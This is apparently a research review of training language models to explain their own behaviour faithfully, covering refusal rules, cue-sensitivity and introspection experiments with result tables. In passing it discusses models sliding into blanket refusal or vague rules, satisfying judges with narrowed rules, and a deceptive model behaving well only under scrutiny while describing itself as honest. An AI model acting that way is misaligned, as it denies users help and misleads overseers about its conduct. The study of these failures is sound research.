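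After training the model, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing Llama's stated rule. They used the two sets of predictions to calculate the normalized simulatability gain, which measures how much the rule improved the predictions. In another test, Gemini wrote new requests that Llama should refuse under its rule, and the researchers counted how many Llama refused. They measured safety by the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

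| Setting | Normalized gain | Refused when the rule implied it | HarmBench attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanation training (λ = 0) | 0.81 | 92% | a smaller fall than in the other settings |
| Mixed training (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour training (λ = 1) | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Explanation training made the rules far more useful for prediction, and behaviour training made the model far safer. Mixed training achieved most of both benefits, so it is the most attractive setting for a developer who wants both.

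The gain was negative after behaviour training for two reasons. First, Gemini's accuracy at predicting Llama without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, because Llama had moved towards the generally cautious behaviour that people expect of an AI assistant. Second, reading the rule made Gemini's predictions worse. The accuracy and the gain together imply that Gemini was right only about 72% of the time with the rule, compared with about 71% with the rule before training.

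These results partly support the idea that each kind of training helps the other. Behaviour training made Llama easier to predict, but not easier to predict from its own rules. Explanation training made Llama slightly safer, even though that training was meant to leave behaviour unchanged.

### An accurate rule can be a weak one

The published examples show how explanation training achieved its gains. In one, a user asks Llama to read university applicants' statements for "cultural fit" and point out whether minority candidates might struggle with the programme's traditional values. The original model agreed to help despite having a rule against promoting discrimination, but the model refused after behaviour training.

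After explanation training, the model still agreed to help with the applications, but its rule for this category now prohibited giving instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives or the home addresses of public figures. The jury's score rose from 0 to 1 because helping with the applications did not break this rule.

The same happened when a user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over product priorities. The explanation-trained model wrote the policy, and its rule about human control of AI now concerned hacking credit card systems and inflicting physical harm. The judges were supposed to answer "no" if a rule was irrelevant to the request, yet all eight accepted this one. The rule's opening words, which named the right category, may have misled them.

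The rise from 36% to 92% is an improvement, because Llama's rules now contain fewer false claims about what it will refuse. But much of the rise may come from the rules covering less. Gemini wrote the test requests from the rules, so when the rules narrowed to extreme harms, the requests became more extreme too. One asked how to engineer a virus that could cause a pandemic. Llama would probably have refused many of these requests before training. The researchers also chose some training settings by their results on a smaller sample of this test, which may have inflated the 92%.

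The gain of 0.81 is stronger evidence, because the 400 borderline requests didn't depend on the rules. With the rule, Gemini's accuracy was about 95%. But from a rule that prohibits only extreme harms, a reader would mostly learn to expect compliance. If Llama complied with nearly all the borderline requests, a simulator that always predicted compliance would also have done well. Comparing Gemini with that simulator would show how much the details of the rules contributed.

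An accurate explanation of a bad rule can still be useful to an auditor. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but a developer who read an accurate statement of it would know exactly what to fix. Explanation training supplies that kind of information, and someone then has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

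Mixed training sometimes produced a different kind of mismatch. In the university example, the model's rule prohibited only graphic violence and sexual content, so a reader would have expected it to comply with the request, but it refused. The jury still gave a perfect score, because refusing doesn't break a rule that only lists things the model won't write.

The underlying problem is that the judges decide whether a response complies with the rule, whereas a reader needs to use the rule to predict the response. Pres and colleagues first asked the judges to estimate how likely each response was under the rule, as in the coin experiment. The estimates varied too little to guide training, and the researchers had trouble getting the judges to apply the rule instead of their own standards for good responses. They call the switch to judging compliance their biggest limitation and suggest larger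 judge models would help.

### Vague rules and blanket refusal

Training that rewards agreement between a model's explanations and its answers can produce explanations that are consistent but uninformative. In early versions of the experiment, Llama often ended up reporting the same general principle, such as "be safe", for every category. These reports may have been true by the model's own idea of safety, but they didn't help anyone predict which requests it would refuse.

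Another trivial solution is for the model to say it refuses everything, and then refuse everything. Unlike "be safe", this makes the model perfectly predictable, but also useless. In the March 2026 version of the position paper, Pres and colleagues had already warned that models might become overly conservative to avoid contradicting themselves, and recommended combining consistency training with rewards for being helpful and specific.

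Self-CTRL's remedies against vague rules were:

- broad categories that didn't overlap, so that one principle couldn't serve for all of them;
- a prompt that demanded concrete criteria for refusing;
- a jury with conflicting values, so that a rule couldn't succeed through one judge's generous reading.

To discourage blanket refusal, behaviour and mixed training added a second reward, from another judge, that penalized refusals the stated rule didn't require. The researchers also kept training the model on ordinary instructions. These measures prevented a complete collapse, but the narrow rules about explosives and credit cards suggest that the model still learned an easy way to be consistent. Those rules are specific, but they omit most of what a reader would want to know about the category.

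The training requests also have to include both requests the model complies with and requests it refuses. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model complied with almost everything even before training. A vague rule and a precise one then received similar scores, because both were consistent with compliance and there were few refusals to distinguish them.

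Qwen's consistency score still rose to around 0.8, but its rules became only slightly more useful for predicting its behaviour. Anyone looking only at the training score would have thought the method had worked. The researchers recommend adding requests close to the boundary, some that the model refuses and some that it answers, but they haven't yet tested this.

The coin experiment avoided these problems because it required a number, which can't be as vague as "be safe". A stated bias of 0.5 is a definite prediction that the flips can contradict. Self-CTRL is therefore most convincing where an explanation has to make definite predictions that the data can prove wrong.

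### Good behaviour that is hard to explain

Pres and colleagues worry that Self-CTRL may discourage effective behaviour that is hard to put into words. A doctor may recognize that a patient is sick without being able to state a rule for doing so. If a model has a similar skill, behaviour training could replace it with cruder behaviour that matches the stated explanation. The risk is greatest when training can change the model's behaviour, but training only the explanations could also do some harm if the penalty against drift is too weak.

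The loss appeared small in the refusal experiment, where scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points of the original. But people can usually state a rule for refusing requests, so the experiment did not test this concern very hard. Tasks that depend on judgement or many small clues would test it better.

The position paper also raises the objection that a model could become consistent by following a coherent but unsafe policy, such as behaving well only when it expects scrutiny. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might simply report its deceptive intent, but this would require the deception to appear in the behaviour sampled during training. Self-CTRL rewards explanations only for fitting those samples, and its developers expect it to miss rare behaviour. A deceptive model that behaved well throughout training could therefore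 earn full reward for describing itself as honest.

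## Can a model learn to say how its own answer would change?

A more direct kind of training asks the model whether a specific edit to the prompt would change its answer. The trainer then makes the edit, checks whether the answer changes, and uses the result as the label, so no judge has to decide whether an explanation fits a behaviour. For the code that Gemma misread, the trainer could ask whether renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change its account of the code. The correct answer is yes.

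Karvonen and colleagues admit that this skill has no direct use, because anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt. The hope is that the skill carries over to questions that nobody can settle by experiment, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They added a cue such as "Hint: A" to each question and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without it. They then trained Qwen to state whether removing the cue would change its answer, and what the new answer would be. This training raised the rate at which Qwen got both parts right from 8.9% to 83.4%. Before it, Qwen predicted a change for under a tenth of the questions, although the cue changed about half of the answers.

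But the 83.4% measures how well the trained Qwen explains the original model. As with Self-CTRL, training a model's explanations can shift its behaviour, so the labels can go out of date. Suppose Qwen followed the cue before training and ignores it afterward. According to the label, removing the cue would still change the answer, so a model that had learned its labels perfectly would now explain its own behaviour incorrectly. Li and colleagues chose to keep the original model as the target and acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

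The model's answers can drift substantially during training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on such labels without any constraint to preserve its original behaviour. Afterwards, it still gave both of its original answers, with and without the cue, on about 54% of questions.

### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Guo and colleagues reduced the drift by adding a second term to the loss:

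loss = −average of log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where q is a question about how the answer would change if the cue were gone, and e is the correct reply for the original model. The second term, the *regularizer*, uses KL divergence to measure how far the current model's probabilities, p, for ordinary answers y to ordinary inputs x have moved from the original model's, p₀. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

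They trained separate models on three tasks. The first used the same MMLU cues as before. In the second, the model judged who was in the wrong in stories from a Reddit forum. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that framed the story in the first or third person. In the third, a system prompt described the user's role, for example as a sex-education teacher, and the model had to say whether its decision to refuse or comply would be the same without that description.

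The regularizer didn't remove all the drift, so on some inputs the original and trained models' behaviour called for different explanations. In these cases, the trained models' explanations matched their current behaviour 79% of the time on MMLU, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals, whereas a model that had only memorized the explanations it was trained on would describe the original behaviour. On MMLU as a whole, the explanations matched current behaviour about 88% of the time and original behaviour 78.5% of the time. The researchers call this closer match to current behaviour *introspective coupling*. Without the regularizer, the models' explanations matched their original behaviour better than their current behaviour.

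This is surprising because none of the training labels described the new behaviour. The model may simply have drifted towards behaviour that is easier for anyone to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on correct explanations of the drifted model. It scored 78.5%, about ten points lower than the drifted model scored at explaining itself after training on outdated labels.

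An experiment with nonsense questions makes it unlikely that the model's behaviour moved towards the explanations it had learned to give, rather than the explanations following the behaviour. Alongside the usual explanation training on MMLU, the model learned set answers to questions such as which label the "Lomar schema" gives to a "sorvian crystal specimen", with no explanations attached. It then correctly explained how a cue affected those answers 90.5% of the time, while a model that had never seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining those answers.

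The model still scored 79.8% on new nonsense questions whose answers it had never practised. It followed the cue every time, so always predicting a change would have been right for about three quarters of the questions. But to be marked correct, the model also had to name the answer it would have given without the cue, and those answers were spread almost evenly over four options.

Coupling also persisted under more realistic training. The researchers mixed explanation training with chat logs, with unusually warm replies that make models more likely to flatter, with general web text, or with blunt refusals. All four mixtures changed the models' behaviour, and the models' explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old. A developer could therefore collect explanation labels once and keep using them through later stages of training.

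### Do the answer and the explanation share a mechanism?

Guo and colleagues suggest that the trained model reuses the computation that produces an answer when it reports on that answer. They tested this with *activation patching* on two questions with the same cue. Removing the cue would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text) from one question's run into the other's, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and the explanation towards those of the source question.

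If the model's answer and its explanation depend on the same activations, a patch that changes one should change the other. Across all positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the regularized model, 0.53 in the unregularized model and 0.20 before training. Some correlation is expected because the explanation prompt contains the whole original question, but that was also true before training, so it can't explain the increase.

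The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give without the cue, which the explanation has to state. For that answer, the two effects were correlated when the researchers patched from a "would change" question into a "would not change" question, but not when they patched in the other direction. They have no explanation for this difference.

### When does coupling appear?

The researchers hypothesize that coupling depends on how well the labels match the model's current behaviour throughout training. If so, the regularizer helps by keeping the model close to the behaviour that the fixed labels describe. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, so very little regularization was enough.

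To test the hypothesis directly, the researchers wrote new labels at every training step. A chosen share matched the model's current behaviour, and the rest were deliberately wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched. At 60% or less, the explanations became poor descriptions of both the current and the original behaviour. The model drifted equally far from its original behaviour at every setting, so closeness to the original can't have caused the difference.

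The 70% figure probably doesn't hold in general, because this experiment used a learning rate five times higher than the main ones. At the usual rate, the wrong labels did too little damage to show a difference between the settings.

Labels from another model also worked. The researchers replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with ones describing Llama-3.1-8B, while still training Qwen to match its explanations to its own behaviour. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of the questions. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's, but accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

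Guo and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile with a 70% threshold. Qwen stayed fairly close to its original behaviour, so Llama's labels could have been right about Qwen only a little more than half the time. Coupling may have survived because the learning rate was lower, or because another model's real answers do less harm than random errors.

The researchers also report evidence against their own account. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from its labels, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, it widened the gap between how well the model explained its current behaviour and its old behaviour. At the lowest rate, where the model drifted least, there was no gap. The researchers call this an open problem and suspect that several factors compete.

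The gap may widen with drift partly because only inputs where the old and current explanations differ can contribute to it, and a model that drifts further has more of these inputs. The gap could therefore widen even if the model favoured its current behaviour in no larger a share of disagreements. But this effect can't fully reconcile the results with the hypothesis, under which heavy drift should have destroyed coupling.

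The main experiments changed all of the model's parameters. With LoRA, which instead trains a small set of added parameters, coupling appeared only when the rank, which controls the size of that set, was fairly high (96 or more).

### Rewarding a mention only when it mattered

A model that can say whether an edit would change its answer may still leave out the cause when asked for an ordinary explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted text into questions and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to say whether it had changed their decision. The models got better at this on questions like those in training, but their explanations still failed to mention the text that had swayed them.

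So they rewarded the explanations themselves, using reinforcement learning. The model answers a question with and without the inserted text, which is either a single random word or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". It then explains the answer it gave with the text present:

| | Explanation mentions the text | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The text changed the decision | reward 1 | reward 0 |
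| The text didn't change the decision | reward 0 | reward 1 |

In half of the training examples, the text had changed the decision, so a model that always mentioned the text, or never did, would get half the reward.

The researchers measured the correlation between whether the text influenced the model's answer and whether the model mentioned the text. The correlation is 1 if the model mentions the text exactly when it influenced the answer, and 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence. If both kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that the model correctly mentioned or omitted the text 83% of the time.

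| Model and inserted text | Test questions, before | After | Unseen datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large. Qwen's skill with opinions carried over completely to unseen datasets, and Llama's carried over only partly. Neither model's skill with random words carried over to any useful degree. Cheah and colleagues describe transfer across datasets as consistent, but their scores for random words contradict this.

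They also emphasize a score of 0.178 as a sign that Llama got better at disclosing opinions after training on random words, but their results table gives that score for the opposite case, training on opinions and testing on random words. The score for the case they discuss was 0.057, only slightly above the 0.038 before training. This is little evidence that the model learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure.

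Checking for a mention of the inserted word is also a crude way to judge an explanation. In one question, Remy was in a hurry to give directions and cut to the chase, and Llama had to choose what Remy would want to do next. One option was to give directions in an organized fashion. When the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into that option, Llama switched to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama explained that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts Llama's answer, but it earned full reward because it contains the inserted word.

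The opposite error also occurs. When the word was "smilingly", Qwen's explanation before training described the sentence as introducing the idea of smiling, but the scoring program counted this as not mentioning the word. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from models learning to repeat the exact word.

Another worry, which the researchers raise themselves, is that the labels may have become outdated. They recorded which insertions changed the original model's decisions and didn't update these records during training, so the scores might have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted towards the old records. They didn't measure this drift, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the original model's decisions or the trained model's. If the scores use the original model's decisions, they don't measure how well the trained model explains itself.

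### Finding surprises in ordinary prompts

Users' prompts seldom include the line "Hint: A". To get more realistic training data, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then searches for the cause.

The model under study first answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. The prompts come mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags anything unexpected that happens in at least 30% of them. It also sets a yes/no question for checking whether a single answer shows the behaviour. Next, an agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and counts how often the behaviour occurs. It repeats this 10 to 15 times with different edits, trying to confirm the likely cause and rule out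 others. A judge then checks whether the experiments support the agent's conclusion, and CHIVE keeps only the well-supported investigations.

The causes of a change in a model's answer are often hard to guess. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

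From each investigation, the researchers make up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between. The misread code shows how this works. Gemma made the mistake in about 87% of its answers to the original prompt:

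| Edit | Mistakes after the edit | Change in points | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | true |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73% | 14 | false |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% | 6 | false |

The false claims are good distractors because each describes an edit the investigator thought was worth trying. Explaining the parameters in a comment, for example, sounds as if it should work. But discarding the middle cases removes the hardest ones, so accuracy on these claims will overstate how well a model can judge an arbitrary edit.

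In training, the model sees one of its own conversations, then a claim about it, and learns to answer "yes" or "no". Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. The investigations cost about $26,000, even with fewer experiments and only 10 answers per edit. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its gains can't have come from copying a stronger model.

Both models improved substantially on investigations they hadn't seen and on conversations from a different source, an automated tool that puts models in risky scenarios. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. On every set, the trained models scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no special training. When the researchers restored the claims their quality filters had removed, both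 models scored slightly higher than Opus. Their advantage came mainly from behaviours with vague causes, where knowing how a model tends to behave presumably helps more than careful reading.

The skill also carried over to planted cues, although the training hadn't targeted them. In this test, the model had always given the answer that the cue suggested, and it had to say whether removing the cue would have changed that answer. The table shows how often each model answered "yes":

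| Model and cue | Cue mattered: before training | After | Cue didn't matter: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% | 82% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU cues | 99% | 83% | 99% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU cues | 19% | 45% | 1% | 1% |

The small model at first said "yes" to everything, but learned to tell when its answer would change, very well for opinions and modestly for MMLU. The large model rarely gave false alarms, but it missed 89% of the cases where a user's opinion had swayed it. The large model's underlying probabilities separated the cases better than its yes/no answers did. This is wider transfer than in Counterfactual Simulation Training, where it was from one planted cue to another, but the models' answers are not yet reliable.

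The MMLU test also has a shortcut. The cues pointed to random options, including correct ones. When a cue pointed to the correct answer, the model would usually have given that answer anyway. A model could therefore score fairly well by checking whether the answer was right, even if it had learned nothing about the cue's effect.

### Asking why

A user who asks a model "why did you do that?" doesn't have an edit in mind and hopes to hear about a cause that nobody had thought to test. To teach the two models to answer such questions, Karvonen and colleagues trained separate copies of them to imitate the investigators' full reports. Each report lists the causes, the experiments that support them and the explanations that the experiments ruled out.

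The results of the main test were much less encouraging. Five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the model's explanation, then judged the same true and false claims as before. A control read only the conversation. Before training, the explanations helped none of the simulators. After training, they helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones worse at judging the claims.

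The trained models had learned to name specific causes of the behaviour and specific edits that would supposedly remove it, but many of these were wrong. Even an unreliable explanation can improve a weak simulator's predictions, because the simulator extracts little from a long conversation on its own. A strong simulator was already predicting well and lost accuracy when it relied on explanations that were confident but wrong. A method that rewards explanations for improving a simulator's predictions would therefore have rewarded these explanations if the simulator was weak.

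The researchers planted cues, asked each model why it had given its answer, and checked whether it cited the cue only when the cue had affected the answer. Qwen3.5-397B improved from 59% to 68%, slightly ahead of Opus at 64%. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. It had learned to cite cues often, but it cited users' opinions almost as often when they hadn't affected its answer (82% of the time) as when they had (84%).

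The researchers warn that both tests may understate what the models learned. The models were trained on long conversations with several plausible causes, but the cue tests were short and had one obvious cause. In the simulator test, a correct explanation may not address the particular edit that the simulator has to judge. For behaviours with a single clear trigger, all the trained models named the trigger more often than before training. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same system produced both the training data and the answers for that test.

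Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model's explanations helped simulators. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Their models explained judgements about records with a few clearly labelled features. Behaviour in an open-ended conversation has far more possible causes, and CHIVE deliberately selects behaviour that looks strange.

### Does the model know anything that an outsider doesn't?

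A model that predicts its own behaviour may be using information inside itself, which researchers call *privileged access*. Or it may have learned from the training examples how it tends to behave, as any other model could. The standard test is to train a second model on the same examples to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, the examples alone can't explain the difference.

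*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced this form of the test. It asked models to predict properties of short answers, such as the second letter or whether the answer would favour the short term. Llama 70B predicted the properties of its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did, at 49.4% to 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

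Testing in both directions matters because a one-way result might only show that one model is the better predictor. Even with both tests, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that a model may predict itself better without introspecting, because of inherent differences between the two models.

Later results disagree:

| Study | What the models had to predict | The model itself | A second model |
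|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 70B gives way when challenged | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | How removing a cue changes Qwen3-8B's answer | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | The same, for a Qwen3-8B that had drifted | 88% | 78.5% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes behaviour on ordinary prompts | no advantage | no disadvantage |

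Binder and colleagues appear twice because they found an advantage in their main experiments but none when a model had to predict whether hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway it. This has led to some confusion. Karvonen and colleagues correctly cite the paper for its null result with hints, and Guo and colleagues are also right to cite it as support for privileged access, based on the main experiments.

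The comparison by Guo and colleagues is unusually demanding because the second model started as an identical copy of the original Qwen and trained on correct labels for the drifted model, while the drifted model had only outdated ones. Binder and colleagues found something similar in 2024. After they trained GPT-4o to behave differently, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, though they had shown it no predictions about the new behaviour.

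The null result from Karvonen and colleagues is also well supported. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. On test sets of more than 1,300 claims each, neither model was better at predicting itself. Li and colleagues, who used planted cues, had found a large advantage for Qwen over Llama.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that broader tasks may need more data before it appears. The training method could also contribute, since they used LoRA with a rank of 64, below the rank at which Guo and colleagues first saw coupling. But Llama 70B's advantage in 2024 also came from LoRA training, so the training method can't be the full explanation.

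A better explanation may be that a model uses its supposed access to itself for *self-simulation*, which Binder and colleagues describe as internally working out the answer it would give and then reporting on it. This is easy with planted cues. When asked what it would answer without "Hint: A", Qwen can just answer the question. Llama's knowledge and mistakes differ from Qwen's, so it would often predict Qwen's answer incorrectly. Qwen would therefore have a real advantage in predicting its own answers without any insight into why it follows cues.

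Self-simulation should fail when the answer is too long to work out internally before replying. In 2024, models did no better than simple guessing at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the main character's name in a story they would write. CHIVE's behaviours mostly occur in long answers, so a model that must immediately say "yes" or "no" has no chance to work through the answer first. Coupling was also weakest for refusals, the only one of the three tasks with free-form replies, which fits this account. The null result for "Are you sure?" fits less well, and no experiment has yet tested the account directly.

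Other evidence suggests that, for explaining a model, being similar to it can matter more than being that model. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's internal features respond to, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. Mayne and colleagues found that models' untrained explanations of themselves helped simulators more than explanations by stronger models from other families. That advantage could come from privileged access, or from a model's explanations drawing on the same knowledge and habits as its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports a negative finding that is harder to explain by shared knowledge. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which sets how random their output is, than other models'.

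If the models trained on CHIVE data learned about themselves only as an outsider would, stale labels should hardly matter to them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so that the labels would not go stale, and its predictions got no better. The penalty is still useful because a developer could add this training at the very end with almost no change to how the finished model ordinarily behaves. But so far, on ordinary prompts, an auditor would learn about as much by giving the conversation to a strong outside model as by asking the trained model about itself.

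## What does the training cost in accuracy and other behaviour?

A model could become more consistent but less useful if it also gets more questions wrong or refuses more harmless requests. After EC-finetuning, LLaMA-2-13B's average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 58.8% on the four training datasets and from 66.5% to 68.8% on the seven unseen ones. Chen and colleagues describe these as modest relative improvements of 5.2% and 4.3%. The method still risks lowering accuracy, because its training answers agree with an explanation even when the explanation is false.

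The averages conceal some large gains and three losses:

| Dataset | Baseline | EC-finetuned | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.1 | 74.4 | +1.3 | 2.3 |
| MedQA-Diff | 52.9 | 56.6 | +3.7 | 3.3 |
| MedQA-Sim | 53.1 | 55.1 | +2.0 | 3.1 |
| MedMCQA | 45.5 | 49.2 | +3.7 | 3.0 |
| *Average, training sets* | 56.1 | 58.8 | +2.7 | |
| BoolQ | 56.1 | 62.9 | +6.8 | 3.3 |
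| Natural Questions | 60.8 | 68.8 | +8.0 | 3.2 |
| MS-Marco | 60.0 | 68.7 | +8.7 | 3.1 |
| OBQA | 78.9 | 74.9 | −4.0 | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Medical | 71.4 | 68.7 | −2.7 | 3.0 |
| PubMedQA | 59.3 | 61.1 | +1.8 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.2 | 76.3 | −2.9 | 2.7 |
| *Average, unseen sets* | 66.5 | 68.8 | +2.3 | |

The last column gives the standard error of each change, calculated from the standard errors that Chen and colleagues report for the two scores in the preprint and treating the scores as independent. A change of less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. By this measure, accuracy clearly rose on Natural Questions and MS-Marco and probably rose on BoolQ. The changes on the four training datasets and on PubMedQA are too small to interpret individually.

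None of the three losses is conclusive either, but the data don't rule out serious harm. On OBQA, for example, the scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 1. That range is probably too wide, because both models presumably answered the same questions, but calculating a more accurate one would require question-by-question results.

The losses occurred on the three unseen datasets where the baseline was most accurate, at 71% to 79%. The four datasets that improved all started at 61% or lower, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. The average gain on unseen data came entirely from the three sets of search-engine questions, where accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points. Accuracy on the other four unseen datasets fell by an average of 2 points.

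Practice with the answer format could explain some of this. All the unseen datasets use yes/no questions, but MedMCQA is multiple-choice, and MedQA probably was too. So the baseline may have practised yes/no questions only on StrategyQA, while EC-finetuning added thousands more. A model that was close to guessing could gain a lot from this practice without learning any new facts.

Across eleven datasets, the correlation between gains in consistency and gains in accuracy was 0.001. With so few datasets, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6, so a trade-off is still possible.

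### When LLaMA-2 wrote its own training data

The clearest sign of a cost is a 5.4% drop in accuracy from the baseline on StrategyQA when LLaMA-2, instead of GPT-4 and Claude-2, generated the training data. Chen and colleagues don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative change. If the baseline was the same 73.1%, accuracy fell to either 67.7% or about 69.2%, compared with 74.4% when the stronger models generated the data. That gap of five to seven points is more than twice its standard error, so the choice of model probably affected accuracy.

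There are two plausible explanations. Training for consistency may always lower accuracy somewhat, for example by teaching a model to apply general rules when it would do better to recall the particular case. The knowledge in GPT-4's and Claude-2's text would then normally offset the loss. Alternatively, the method may be harmless when the training data is accurate, and LLaMA-2 may have lost accuracy because it was trained on its own mistakes.

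One demonstration in Claude-2's prompt shows how a false explanation can produce a false answer. The starter question is whether gorillas fight with panda bears. The explanation is that both are herbivores and "Herbivores do not fight with other herbivores." The implied answer of no is reasonable because the two animals live on different continents, but the rule is false.

Suppose the follow-up question is whether male deer fight each other. (This question is invented; the published one asks about herbivores and carnivores, and the starter doesn't settle it.) The training example would then develop as follows:

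1. When asked directly, LLaMA-2 answers yes. This is true but contradicts the rule.
2. The model writing the data sees the rule and has instructions to stick to it. It writes that deer are herbivores, that herbivores do not fight other herbivores, and that the answer is therefore no.
3. LLaMA-2 trains on that reply without seeing the question about gorillas.

If the training works, LLaMA-2 replaces its true answer about deer with a false one that matches its explanation. It is also trained to state the false rule, which could affect its answers about rams or elephants. The published accuracy figures cover only the original questions, so they would not reflect the error about deer unless it also affected an answer to one of those questions.

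Claude-2 would make this mistake too, because it has the same instruction. But LLaMA-2 would probably add more mistakes of its own when it misread a starter or filled a gap with a wrong fact. Three experiments could help separate the explanations:

| Experiment | If consistency training itself lowers accuracy | If LLaMA-2 learned its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the false answers from LLaMA-2's data before training | accuracy still falls | accuracy recovers |
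| Have a much stronger model write its own training data | accuracy falls | accuracy holds |
| Have Claude-2 answer the follow-up questions without seeing the starters | accuracy rises more than with EC-finetuning | accuracy rises about as much |

The experiment with a stronger model would be the most informative, because there would be no outside teacher whose effect could mask a decline in accuracy or other behaviour, and the model would make fewer errors to learn from.

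Learned errors are probably the main cause of the fall on StrategyQA. LLaMA-2 got about a quarter of that dataset's questions wrong even after ordinary fine-tuning, so it was likely to write many false answers, although having the starter in its prompt would have helped. The losses on OBQA, ARC-Easy and MMLU-Medical fit better with the idea that the training does damage that is hidden on other datasets. LLaMA-2 had less to learn from GPT-4 and Claude-2 about questions it could already answer, so any damage would be easier to see on these datasets.

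### Accuracy after Counterfactual Simulation Training

Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) is less likely to lower accuracy, because it rewards reasoning that helps predict the answers the model already gives. Hase and Potts suspect that also rewarding correct answers would easily remove the usual loss of one or two percentage points, but they haven't tested this.

In a separate test, they trained gpt-oss-120b on school science questions from ARC and tested it on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They chose questions on which reasoning helps a lot (it added 20 points to another model's accuracy), so any damage to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning should have lowered its accuracy. Accuracy on these questions was 90.2% before training and 90.1% afterward. Accuracy on ARC stayed at 98.5%.

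This result suggests that the training doesn't cause large losses. But even with 1,000 questions, chance can move such a comparison by a couple of points, so the training could still cause small losses like those seen elsewhere.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss other kinds of damage. Hase and Potts mention that CST made models worse at rewriting reasoning, so they used a copy without CST training for that step, but they don't say how much worse the models became. A developer using CST on a general-purpose model would need to check its writing and editing as well as its multiple-choice scores.

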